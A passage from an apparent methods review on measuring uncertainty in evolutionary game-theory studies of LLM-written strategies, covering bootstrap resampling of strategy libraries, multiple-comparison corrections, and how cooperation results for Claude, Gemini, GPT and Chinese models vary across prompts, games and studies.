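Library error can be smaller than this. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive Default strategies never cooperate with each other, and when they play cooperative strategies both sides earn about 1.89 points a round. A library of 10 strategies that always defect and 15 that defect first and then copy the opponent's last move would produce almost the same payoffs. If the actual library has this mix, new libraries would typically contain between 10 and 20 of the copying strategies. But the chance of aggression taking over a population that starts with eight aggressors would only range from about 14% to 12%, because more copying raises both sides' payoffs by nearly the same amount. The size of library error therefore depends on how the strategies differ, and researchers have to estimate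 it separately for each library.

### Resampling the library

The obvious way to measure library error is to ask the model for many new libraries. A cheaper method, the *bootstrap*, treats the 25 strategies as a miniature version of everything the model might write and draws new libraries from them. For three attitudes, it works as follows:

1. Play every strategy against every other and against itself, and store both players' average payoffs from each match.
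2. Draw 25 aggressive strategies at random from the original 25, putting each one back before the next draw. Do the same for the cooperative and the neutral strategies.
3. Average the stored payoffs over the strategies drawn, which gives a new payoff table.
4. Solve the population process with this table for each starting mix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

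A resampled library contains, on average, 16 of the original 25 strategies, some of them more than once. Because copies of the same strategy can meet, the procedure needs matches of each strategy against itself, which the published tournaments leave out. Apart from those 75 extra matches, it uses only the stored results, so it requires no further calls to a model.

Step 3 must use the same draw for every entry in the table. If a resampled library contains a cooperative strategy three times, that strategy must count three times both in the payoffs cooperative strategies earn against every attitude and in the payoffs every attitude earns against them. Separate draws for each entry would not account for one unusual strategy affecting several entries at once.

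Suppose the researcher in the example got a library with one unconditional cooperator, and so an estimate of 25%. An interval based on 500 simulated runs would extend from about 21% to 28% and exclude the correct figure. The bootstrap interval, 20% to 37%, includes it. Across all the libraries the researcher might have received, the bootstrap interval would contain the correct figure about 92% of the time, slightly less than the intended 95%. The interval based on simulated runs would contain it only a third of the time.

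### Why matches are the wrong thing to resample

Resampling matches would treat the 625 pairings between an aggressive and a cooperative strategy as independent, but each strategy takes part in 25 of them. In the library with one unconditional cooperator, the aggressive strategies earn 5 points in 25 pairings and about 1 point in the other 600. If the model hadn't written that one cooperator, all 25 high payoffs would disappear.

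Resampling the 625 pairings as if they were independent gives a standard error of 0.03 points for the average payoff. Resampling the strategies gives 0.16, five times as large. With the smaller error, the interval for aggression's chance of taking over would shrink to 23–27% and again exclude the correct figure.

A simple model of payoffs explains the difference. Write the payoff of aggressive strategy i against cooperative strategy j as an overall average plus three deviations. One belongs to the aggressive strategy, one to the cooperative strategy and one to that particular pairing. If their variances are s²ₐ, s²꜀ and s²ₚ, the variance of the average over all pairings is

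s²ₐ/25 + s²꜀/25 + s²ₚ/625.

Having 625 pairings reduces only the sampling error from variation specific to each pairing. In the example, all the variation comes from the cooperative strategies, so the relevant sample size is 25.

When models choose their moves live, there is no library, and each game is a new sample of the model's behaviour. Games should then be resampled whole, because the moves within a game depend on one another, as do the players' scores. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* resamples whole games.

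### Strategies that never turned up

The bootstrap can only draw strategies that are already in the library. This is a problem for Qwen3-Max's Default library, in which all 25 strategies for a given attitude cooperate equally often. Every resampled library would produce nearly the same payoffs, so the interval would have almost no width.

A sample of 25 strategies is too small to show that a model never writes a particular kind. If one in ten of a model's cooperative strategies were unconditional, a library of 25 would contain none about 7% of the time, as in the top row of the example. If something never appears in 25 independent samples, we can be 95% confident only that it makes up less than about 11% of what the model writes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* similarly warns that a zero-width interval doesn't show that a model always behaves the same way.

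For a library this uniform, the researcher should report the 11% limit, and could also recalculate the result with one or two plausible but unseen strategies added. Generating more strategies would be better still. Zúñiga Bolívar paid an average of 2.2 cents per strategy in the August study, so going from 25 to 100 per attitude for one model and prompt style would cost about $5. Using 512 strategies per attitude, as Willis and colleagues did in their 2026 study of larger groups, would cut the library error in the example from about 10 points to about 2.

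### When a small difference decides the outcome

A small error in a payoff usually causes a small error in the result for a group of twelve, but it can reverse the result in a large population.

With ChatGPT-4o's Default payoffs, a very large population that starts with two-thirds aggressors ends up cooperating, because the share of aggressors is below the 78% threshold. If cooperative strategies really earned 1.35 points a round against aggressive ones instead of 1.55, the threshold would fall to just under two-thirds and aggression would take over. In a group of twelve with eight aggressors, the same change raises aggression's chance of winning only from 58% to 66%. An error of 0.2 points is plausible with 25 strategies, since the standard error in the example was 0.16.

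*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, a November 2026 study, ran into this problem with live play. Its agents all used the model Gemma-3-12B and differed only in their personas. A neutral agent had no special instructions, a benevolent one cared about its opponent's payoff as much as its own, and a deceptive one could mislead its opponent. Each pairing played the prisoner's dilemma 15 times with messages and 15 times without, for 30 rounds and with 10% action noise. The paper prints this payoff table, in points per round to the row player:

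| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The researchers used replicator dynamics, the equation for very large populations, to find which single-persona populations are stable. An all-neutral population is unstable because a benevolent newcomer earns 2.34 points per round against neutral agents, while neutral agents earn 2.33 against each other. The difference is about 4.5 points over the 450 rounds that each pairing played. If the neutral agents had cooperated with each other in two or three of the rounds in which both defected, the all-neutral population would have been stable.

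To allow for such luck, the researchers resampled the games within each pairing 2,000 times and rebuilt the payoff table each time. They then reported how often each population was stable:

- Without messages, the all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the resampled tables, the all-deceptive one in 26% and the all-benevolent one in 21%. The figures add up to more than 100% because several populations can be stable under the same payoffs.
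- With messages, the all-benevolent population was stable in 70%.

The paper doesn't label the payoff table it prints, but the payoffs almost certainly come from the games with messages. The benevolent persona earns the most against every opponent in the table, so only the all-benevolent population is stable. That fits the results with messages but would be very odd in the games without them, where most of the resampled tables made the all-neutral population stable. The 86% therefore refers to a payoff table that the paper doesn't print.

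These percentages are much more informative than calling a population stable or unstable. The all-benevolent population was unstable in 30% of the resampled tables, so the main finding is less secure than the paper's phrase "coherent flow toward benevolent cooperators" suggests.

It would be useful to report the average payoff at the end of each resampled calculation as well as how often each population is stable, because the frequency alone doesn't show how much stability matters. Suppose neutral agents earned 2.35 against each other, so that an all-neutral population was stable. In a population with only neutral and benevolent agents, the benevolent ones would still spread once they made up more than about 14%. The difference of a hundredth of a point would change the outcome only in a population that started out almost entirely neutral. The effect there would be large, because an all-neutral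 population earns 2.33 points a round and an all-benevolent one earns 1.90.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* reported outcomes this way. In a population of 30 with a 10% risk of catastrophe, Qwen3-235B had practically all the stationary mass, and groups of its agents never reached the contribution target. It remained the winner in 95% of the resamples. Yet the 95% interval for how often groups reached the target ran from 0% to 67%, because in the other resamples much of the mass went to models whose groups do reach it. An interval this wide can mean that the data fit two quite different outcomes, with little in between.

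### Games known only from samples

The same problem arises whenever researchers have to estimate a game's payoffs by running it. Vorobeychik analysed such "simulation-based games" in 2010, and *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) also studies them. In 2014, Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman used the bootstrap to estimate how much a player in such a game could gain by abandoning a supposed equilibrium.

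If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, the difference between two payoffs is wrong by at most 2ε. A population that is stable by more than 2ε in the estimated table is therefore stable in the true one. In the games with messages, the all-benevolent population is stable by 0.06 points, so every payoff would have to be accurate to within 0.03 to guarantee the result. Settling the difference between 2.34 and 2.33 would take an accuracy of 0.005. That is one sixth of 0.03, and would require 36 times as many games, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of games.

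Accuracy matters more when selection is strong. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland et al., 2019) gives a number of games per combination of strategies that is enough for a reliable alpha-Rank result. When selection intensity is finite, the guarantee contains a term that grows exponentially with the intensity. When it is infinite, only the order of the payoffs matters, so the ranking is exactly right once the data order every relevant pair correctly. Ordering payoffs that are close together then takes a very large number of games.

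The guarantees assume that the games are independent samples. If the aim is to learn about the model, replayed matches between the same 25 strategies aren't independent, so a researcher can't reach the required number of games just by running the tournament more often.

Researchers can also choose where to collect more data. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, developed a method that picks the next payoff to sample by how much information it is expected to add about the final ranking. A similar method would work for strategy libraries. In the example with unconditional cooperators, all the library error comes from the cooperative strategies, so asking the model for more aggressive ones would cost money without reducing that error. Resampling one attitude at a time would show which contributes most to the error.

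### How many repetitions are enough

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight models play five two-player games live, with 300 independent repetitions, or seeds, for each pairing. They point out that about five repetitions often stabilise results on question-answering benchmarks. Games need many more because the opponent's behaviour also varies.

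In Cournot duopoly, a game in which two firms decide how much to produce, it took 20 seeds to put 95% of the model pairs in the same order as the full data did. It took 200 in Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a budget among several battlefields. Nearly all the models split their Blotto budget evenly, so there was little difference between them to detect. Cooperative and neutral strategies in the prisoner's dilemma are hard to separate for the same reason.

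More seeds eventually stopped helping. The share of model pairs with a detectable difference levelled off at around 150 seeds, and a formula that Mammadli and colleagues take from Miller's 2024 paper on error bars for evaluations explains why. If two models each play K seeds against the same M opponents, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√((ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/K) / M).

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of each model's score across seeds against the same opponent, and ω² is the variance of the difference between the models across opponents. Running more seeds (a larger K) reduces only the error from variation between seeds. An error of ω/√M remains however large K is, and only adding opponents can reduce it.

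In the evolutionary studies, sampled strategies take the place of opponents, and repeated matches and simulated runs take the place of seeds. The 2026 prisoner's dilemma studies raised the number of runs from 100 to 500 but kept the number of strategies at 25 for each attitude. A bootstrap would show whether 25 strategies were enough for a given library. If resampling the strategies changes the result by much less than 2 points, as it might for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25 are probably enough, unless the model also writes rare strategies that the library missed. If the result changes by 10 points, the money and time would be better spent on new strategies.

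## Comparing models and comparing studies

A comparison between two models contains the errors of both. If each share is typically off by 2.2 points, the difference is typically off by 3.1, because the squares of independent errors add. The published comparisons allow for this simulation error but not for library error. Several also compare results from different studies, or models whose strategies went through different translators.

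### Has Claude become less sensitive to noise?

In the 2025 study, action noise lowered the takeover share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies by about 13 points, averaged over the three prompt styles. In the May 2026 study, it lowered the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 6 points. Zúñiga Bolívar had predicted that newer models would handle noise better, and the difference of 6 to 7 points fits that prediction.

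The usual test divides the difference between two models' results by its standard error to get a number called z. If the models were equal, z would fall below −1.96 or above 1.96 only 5% of the time, and researchers usually call a difference that large significant.

Under a single prompt, each model's loss is the difference between two shares, one with noise and one without. The comparison therefore involves four shares, two from 100 runs and two from 500. With the largest possible simulation error for each, the standard error is

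√(5² + 5² + 2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 7.7 points.

Zúñiga Bolívar reports a standard error of 7.8 points and a z of about 0.9. That is the error for one prompt, but the gap is an average over three. The runs for each prompt are independent, so averaging divides the error by √3. With this reduction, and with the published shares in place of the worst case, the standard error is 4.4 points and z is about 1.5. Zúñiga Bolívar left out the reduction on the grounds that the prompts are a fixed factor. But the reduction applies when the prompts are fixed, because the average is over these three prompts and no others.

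The gap isn't statistically significant by either calculation, and the May study calls it only suggestive. With the smaller error, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 15 points, so the newer model could be slightly worse or almost immune.

The test also had little chance of finding an improvement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether further training has changed a model's behaviour, and states the smallest change that each test would detect 80% of the time. By that standard, the smallest detectable change here is 2.8 standard errors, or about 12 points. The study would have detected the improvement reliably only if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had lost almost nothing to noise.

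Nearly all of the gap comes from one prompt style, Refine. The newer model lost 3 points less than the older one under Default, 3 points more under Prose and 18 points less under Refine. The Refine gap has a z of 2.4 by itself, but it's the largest of three, and the largest of several noisy results tends to be exaggerated. It would be worth testing again with new strategies.

The result also depends on which share the researcher counts. The next table averages over the three prompt styles, from the balanced mix.

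| Model | Fall in all-cooperative runs | Rise in all-aggressive runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 points | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 points | 17 points |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6 points | 7 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 15 points | 17 points |

Measured by aggressive takeovers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks more sensitive to noise than its predecessor, by 5 points (z = 1.6). OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.4 Mini, looks worse than ChatGPT-4o on both cooperative takeovers (z = 2.1) and aggressive ones (z = 3.0), though it is a small model for its generation and so not a straightforward successor. Still, these comparisons show no sign of a general trend towards robustness.

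None of these z-values includes library error. The noisy games probably used separate libraries, so the Claude comparison depends on twelve of them, one for each combination of two models, three prompts, and noise or no noise. If a new library from the same model and prompt typically changed the cooperative share by 5 points, the standard error would rise from 4.4 to 7.2 points and z would fall to 0.9. The two models' strategies also had different translators.

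Zúñiga Bolívar considered rerunning Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 500 runs but decided against it, because adding one experiment to settle one disappointing result would mean choosing the analysis based on the results. That's a reasonable worry, but a plan to rerun every 2025 library would avoid it. Willis and colleagues published their strategies, so this would take only computing time. The reruns would cut the simulation error of the Claude gap from 4.4 to 2.5 points, although the library error would remain.

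A small difference between two models can also mislead, because it may be much larger from another starting mix. The May study describes the two Claude models as virtually indistinguishable because aggression took over in 4% of balanced Default runs for the older model and 2% for the newer. From the 8:2:2 mix, the shares were 36% and 12% (z = 4.8). Aggression so rarely took over from the balanced mix for either model that the two shares could differ only slightly.

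### Tests between providers

In the May study's balanced Default populations, aggression took over in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 69 aggressive takeovers and GPT-5.4 Mini had 8, out of 500 runs each, which gives a z of 7.24. If the true shares for these two libraries were equal, a gap this large would practically never occur.

Four models make six pairs, and testing all of them creates more chances for a false alarm. With six independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would come out significant 26% of the time even if no models differed. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore used Holm's correction, which works with p-values. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. For six comparisons, the procedure is:

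1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on up to 0.05.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. That comparison and all later ones count as not significant.

This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Three of the six pairs passed, and all three involve Gemini 3.1 Pro.

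*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the same correction to every pair of models, so that researchers can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report. The May study also reports tests outside its set of six. One compares rates of aggressive takeover from a starting mix of 8:2:2, which were 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (z = 17.2). But the 65% comes from the Prose prompt and the 12% from the Default prompt. Under Prose, the rates were 65% for Gemini and 32% for Claude, and under Default they were 24% and 12%. These gaps are still large, but part of the 53-point difference comes from the prompts.

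Holm's correction also takes the standard errors as given. If they leave out library error, every p-value is too small before the correction starts. Nobody has measured how much the aggressive share varies between libraries from the same model, so the following is only an illustration. Suppose it typically varies by 5 points. The standard error of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini would then be

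√(5² + 5² + 1.7²) ≈ 7.3 points,

where 1.7 is the simulation error of the difference. The gap of about 12 points would have a z of 1.7 instead of 7.2, which isn't significant even without Holm's correction. A variation of about 3 points would be enough to make it fail Holm's first limit. Libraries from GPT-5.4 Mini may vary less than this, since aggression almost never wins with its strategies, and z would then be somewhat higher.

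More simulated runs would make the problem worse. With 50,000 runs per model, z would grow to about 72, although the researcher would still have only one library from each. Messing (2026) shows this effect in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. Intervals that ignored one source of variation contained the true value less often as the data grew, because they kept shrinking around an estimate that was still inaccurate. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small.

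On ordinary benchmarks, repetition is more useful. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when models are compared, variation in their answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers helped a lot. The evolutionary studies already average over their 500 runs.

A null test would show whether this matters. Kaplan takes two independent samples of answers from the same model and compares them as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of such comparisons should come out significant. On questions about self-interest, 2 of 40 did. Zúñiga Bolívar could do the same by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro for a second library and testing it against the first. If libraries varied by 5 points, the published test would show a significant difference between two libraries from the same model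 more than half the time.

Even with the published z-values, the tests give little support to the May study's conclusion that the provider matters most. Gemini 3.1 Pro differs from Google's other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost as clearly as it does from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which come from three different providers, don't differ significantly from one another. One model has an unusual Default library, and the study's data can't show whether that model's provider is the reason. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that provider, model and translator are mixed together in these comparisons.

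### Tests between Chinese labs

The August study avoids the last of these problems by using the same translator for all four labs. Its tests also show how Holm's limits work in practice.

| Pair | Aggressive takeover | z | p-value | Holm's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 9%, 1% | 5.89 | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 |
| Qwen3-Max, GLM-5.1 | 1%, 8% | 5.43 | below 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
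| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 | 9%, 2% | 4.95 | below 0.0001 | 0.0125 |
| Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 | 2%, 8% | 4.46 | below 0.0001 | 0.0167 |
| Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 | 1%, 2% | 1.30 | 0.19 | 0.0250 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 | 9%, 8% | 0.56 | 0.58 | not reached |

Four pairs pass the significance test. Zúñiga Bolívar had decided in advance that one would be enough to conclude that Chinese models don't all behave alike. These gaps are smaller than the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even less library error would erase them. If libraries from each model varied by 2 points, the top pair would narrowly miss its limit, the procedure would stop there, and no pair would count as significant.

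Zúñiga Bolívar tentatively sorts the labs into two groups, with Qwen and Kimi resisting aggression and DeepSeek and GLM yielding to it. This grouping depends on the Default prompt. Under Prose, aggression took over in more of Kimi's runs than DeepSeek's, with 18% versus 13% from the balanced mix and 57% versus 48% from 8:2:2.

The prompt style made more difference than the lab. The study has twelve aggressive shares for balanced populations without noise, one for each combination of four labs and three prompts. The standard way to divide up their variation is to compare each lab's average and each prompt's average with the overall average. By this measure, the prompt accounts for 67% of the variation and the lab for 23%. When populations start at 8:2:2, the figures are 46% and 40%. The paper concludes that cooperative disposition is set at the level of the lab, but its tests compare labs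 under only one of the three prompts.

### Chinese and Western models

The August study also compares the two groups of models by counting the combinations in which the cooperative attitude won most runs. The count was 6 of 12 for the Chinese models and 9 of 12 for the Western ones (z = −1.26, p = 0.21).

The count of nine comes from the first version of the May study. Zúñiga Bolívar later replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro's incomplete Prose and Refine libraries, along with the corresponding libraries for noisy games, following a plan registered in advance. The corrected count is ten.

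With ten, the shared rate across both groups is 16/24, and the test becomes

z = (6/12 − 10/12) / √((16/24)(8/24)(1/12 + 1/12)) = −1.73,

with a p-value of 0.08. This formula is rough for such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which works out the probabilities directly, gives 0.40 with the old count and 0.19 with the new one. Both tests also treat the twelve combinations as independent, although each model supplies three of them.

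Correcting a single condition thus moved the published test from nowhere near significant to fairly close, which is another reason to distrust a count with so many near-ties. With the nine cooperative wins that the Chinese models had after the partial retranslation, the difference almost disappears.

The correction also provides some evidence about library error, because it is the closest thing in these studies to two samples from the same model and prompt. The Index of Differential Capabilities for Gemini 3.1 Pro under Refine was 0.84 with 7 strategies and 0.925 with the full library. The index is calculated from average payoffs over repeated tournaments, without simulated populations, so most of the change must come from the strategies themselves. However, a full library should vary much less than one with 7 strategies.

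How often aggression took over is a better measure for comparing the groups. Under Default, the average from the balanced mix was 5.0% for both. Treating each model as one observation gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 9 points. This interval includes library error, because each model has its own library and the spread between models reflects that, but it doesn't account for the different translators. So there's no evidence of a difference between Chinese and Western models, but with four models on each side, a fairly large one could still exist.

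Zúñiga Bolívar draws a stronger conclusion, that the lab matters more than the region, because the Chinese models differ by up to 8 points while the two regional averages are equal. But the range across four models usually exceeds the difference between two averages, even when neither lab nor region has any effect. If all eight results came from the same bell curve, the range within one group would average about 3.6 times the gap between the two groups' means.

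### What the second translation could detect

As a check on the August study's translator, DeepSeek V4 recoded 8 of the 75 strategies in each library. The paper reports that this changed the equilibrium shares by an average of 2.8 points, and it describes the aggressive results as unaffected by the translator.

The 2.8 matches the change in the cooperative share alone. The table compares the average changes with those expected by chance if both sets of 500 runs used the same programs.

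| Share | Average change after recoding | Expected from simulation error alone |
|---|---|---|
| All aggressive | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| All cooperative | 2.8 points | 2.5 points |
| All neutral | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |

The recoding therefore had no visible effect on any of the three. The most frequent winner changed in five of the twelve combinations, but rerunning the original programs would probably have changed it in about three, and five isn't unusual. Two of the five were originally exact ties, at least in the rounded shares.

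This test was too small to detect anything but a large effect. For one library, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 5.5 points in the aggressive share. If the effect grows in proportion to the number recoded, a complete retranslation would have to move the share by about 50 points to produce that change. Pooling all twelve libraries lowers the required full effect to around 16 points, provided the translator shifts every result in the same direction. By comparison, the labs differ by at most 8 points under Default.

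The planned criterion for the check was also too strict. It required the shares to stay within 2.2 points of the originals, which is the error of a single share. The difference between two such shares has an error of about 3.1 points, so the cooperative share would fail the check almost half the time even if the programs were identical.

DeepSeek V4 was an awkward choice of second translator because DeepSeek also made one of the four models in the study. That model's Default library had the largest change in aggressive takeover, from 9% to 13%. A change of that size is not surprising as the largest of twelve, but using a translator from outside the comparison would have avoided any concern that DeepSeek V4 treated its own company's model differently. Recoding all 75 strategies in a few libraries would also be a much stronger test than recoding 8 in each.

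### Designing a sound comparison

Most of these problems have cheap solutions. To compare two models, a researcher could do the following:

- **Use one pipeline.** Give both models the same prompts, in the same period, and have one outside model translate all the strategies. Run old and new libraries through the same code instead of taking the old results from a paper.
- **Generate several libraries per model.** Ask for each one separately, and check automatically that it has 25 working strategies for every attitude. Comparing libraries from the same model then serves as a null test.
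- **Pair whatever can be paired.** Use the same random seeds for both models, so that luck in the copying affects them in similar ways.
- **Report the difference with its interval**, and say how large a difference the study could have detected.
- **Fix the plan in advance**, including the main measure, the prompts, the starting mixes and the number of libraries.

Pairing reduces error less here than in an ordinary benchmark. When two models take the same exam, many of the same questions are hard for both, and comparing the models question by question removes the variation this causes. In one of Wang's examples, pairing and averaging together cut the standard error from 6 points to between 1 and 2. But two models that write their own strategies have no questions in common. Shared random seeds reduce only simulation error, which the researcher can nearly eliminate by solving the equations.

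Pairing helps more when one model plays under two conditions. To measure the effect of flipped moves, researchers should use the same library with and without noise, so that an unusually forgiving set of strategies affects both results. Suppose results vary across libraries with a standard deviation of 5 points in each condition. With separate libraries, the library error of the difference is 7.1 points. Using the same library in both conditions reduces it to 3.2 points if the two results have a correlation of 0.8.

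With L libraries per model, the researcher can calculate the interval from the libraries' own results. If each library from one model can be paired with one from the other, for example because both came from the same prompt wording, the researcher can take the difference within each pair. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those differences divided by √L. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for two models that answer the same questions, and extends it to larger sets of models.

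The plan matters because researchers have many reasonable choices. In the Claude comparison, switching from cooperative to aggressive takeover reversed the direction of the result. Zúñiga Bolívar registered the hypotheses of both studies before seeing the data, which is better than usual in this field. But a registered test can still use the wrong standard error.

Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and one of the clearest shifts was a drop of about 18 points in how often a retrained model gave the unselfish answer. Kaplan wrote new questions for that behaviour before the main experiment, and the drop shrank to 12 points. Claude's 18-point gap under Refine also turned up along the way, so it should be retested with new libraries.

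At the August study's price of $39.90 for 1,800 strategies, a library of 75 costs only about $1.66. The table shows how the number of libraries would affect a comparison of two models under one prompt. It again assumes that libraries vary by 5 points and that solving the equations has removed the simulation error.

| Libraries per model | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time | Strategies needed | Cost |
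|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 20 points | 150 | $3 |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 9 points | 750 | $17 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 6 points | 1,500 | $33 |
| 20 | 1.6 points | 4 points | 3,000 | $67 |

The real requirements would be slightly higher for small numbers of libraries, because the researcher has to estimate the variation from the same few results. With one library per model, the researcher would have to estimate it by resampling the library's strategies. Ten libraries for every combination in the August study, including the separate ones for noisy games, would cost about $400.

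One large library would reduce the error by about as much as several small ones with the same total. Willis and colleagues used large libraries in 2026, generating 9,216 strategies, which would cost about $200 at the August study's rate. They replaced the manual check of every program with an automatic one, which is necessary at this scale. But the standard errors they report come from repeated simulations with the same libraries. Splitting each set of 512 strategies into 16 groups of 32 and comparing the groups would show how much the results depend on the sample, without generating more strategies.

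Costs vary a lot between models. Zúñiga Bolívar had planned to test Kimi K2.6, but each strategy cost 14 cents and took almost five minutes, compared with 0.4 cents and 80 seconds for Kimi K2.5. Ten libraries from Kimi K2.6 would cost $105 and take about 60 hours if it wrote one strategy at a time, or a few hours with 20 requests running at once.

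## Do the results hold in other games and say something about the model?

In the Moran studies, aggressive strategies seldom take over a balanced population when there is no noise. But those studies all use the same game, 1,000-round matches and strategies written on request. Researchers who changed these conditions often found that different strategies won.

### How long the players expect to meet

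In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros let the models choose each move live and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Most of their seven tournaments started with two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model, for a total of 24 players. After each of five phases, they multiplied each type's number of players by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded the result.

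When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from 2 players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and died out by the third phase. The other eight survivors used a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting, so the final population would have earned about 1 point per player per round.

Gemini's choice makes sense. The table shows the expected points from a whole match against tit-for-tat, ignoring the 30-round limit in these tournaments. The last column applies the two-type Moran formula to four constant defectors and eight tit-for-tat players, with a neutral baseline of 33%.

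| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds | Points for always cooperating | Points for always defecting | Defection takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 | 4% |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 | 18% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 | 85% |

In 1,000-round matches, the last figure would be about 1%. Match length can therefore determine which type wins. The Moran studies used a length that strongly favours reciprocity, so their results are weak evidence about assistants that meet once or twice.

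When matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, the population with the newer models didn't change in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium "sweet spot", but rounding could also explain it, because a type with two players has to score about 12% above the average to gain a third, or 13% below it to lose one. They ran each tournament only once, so small differences, such as three OpenAI players against two Gemini players in one of the 10% tournaments, are weak evidence. Gemini's growth from 2 players to 16 is much harder to explain by luck.

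### When partners change

Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a game in which players can't rely on meeting the same partner again. Twelve copies of one model each start with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, donors decide how much to give a recipient, who receives twice that amount. Donors can see what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

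After ten generations, average final resources differed widely between the models. The charts' scales go up to 6,000 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 600 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40 for GPT-4o. Only Claude's populations tended to become more generous, but they varied a lot across the five runs.

Selection may not be the only reason Claude's strategies become more generous. New agents rewrite what they read, so the strategies could drift towards generosity even if survival were random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and adds a condition without selection, which serves the same purpose as the neutral baseline in a Moran process. The Moran studies avoid the problem because they copy attitudes exactly.

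Tewolde and colleagues give a more direct comparison, since their six models played the same four dilemmas with and without help in sustaining cooperation. In one-shot games, the newer models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time and compared payoffs on their scale, where full cooperation scores 1:

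- **Repetition** with the same partners, and an 80% chance of another round, gave an average of 0.59.
- **Reputation**, with new partners each round and a record of their past moves, gave 0.32. It gave only 0.23 when the record also covered the partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation**, in which players can hand their decision to a program whose rules they know, gave 0.70.
- **Contracts**, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each does, gave 0.80.

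Replicator dynamics raised payoffs to at least 0.99 under mediation and contracts, as it did under repetition. Copying success can therefore help cooperation a great deal if cooperating is already in a player's interest. The gap between repetition and reputation suggests that meeting the same partner again matters a lot, because retaliation then falls on the player who defected.

### Do the models rank the same way?

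| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Resources in a population of one model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Gemini 1.5 Flash, then GPT-4o |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, three-model tournament | Players at the end, from four each | Gemini 2.5 Flash 6, Claude 3 Haiku 5, GPT-4o mini 3 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Payoffs with many partners | Gemini 3 Flash best overall, GPT-4o worst |
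| *Cooperation Without Adaptation* | Payoff in groups of one model | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, GPT-5.6 Luna 19.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 18.9 |

Gemini models came first in three of the four studies, and GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini came last in three. The GPT models did badly for different reasons. GPT-4o mini died out in the 75% tournament because it kept cooperating with defectors, whereas GPT-4o's populations in the donation game stayed poor because donors gave so little. In the games of Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best and then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

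Gemini is just as hard to characterise. Gemini 2.5 Flash won the 75% tournament by defecting, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite earned the most in the collective-risk game by contributing exactly an equal share. They are also different models with the same brand name. The rankings agree somewhat on which models earn more, but they don't show that a provider's models have a stable disposition to cooperate or exploit.

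### Cooperative pairs and selfish crowds

In the Moran studies, populations usually end up cooperative or neutral, but Willis and colleagues found in 2026 that selfish users took over when assistants played in groups of 64. Several differences between the studies could explain the different outcomes.

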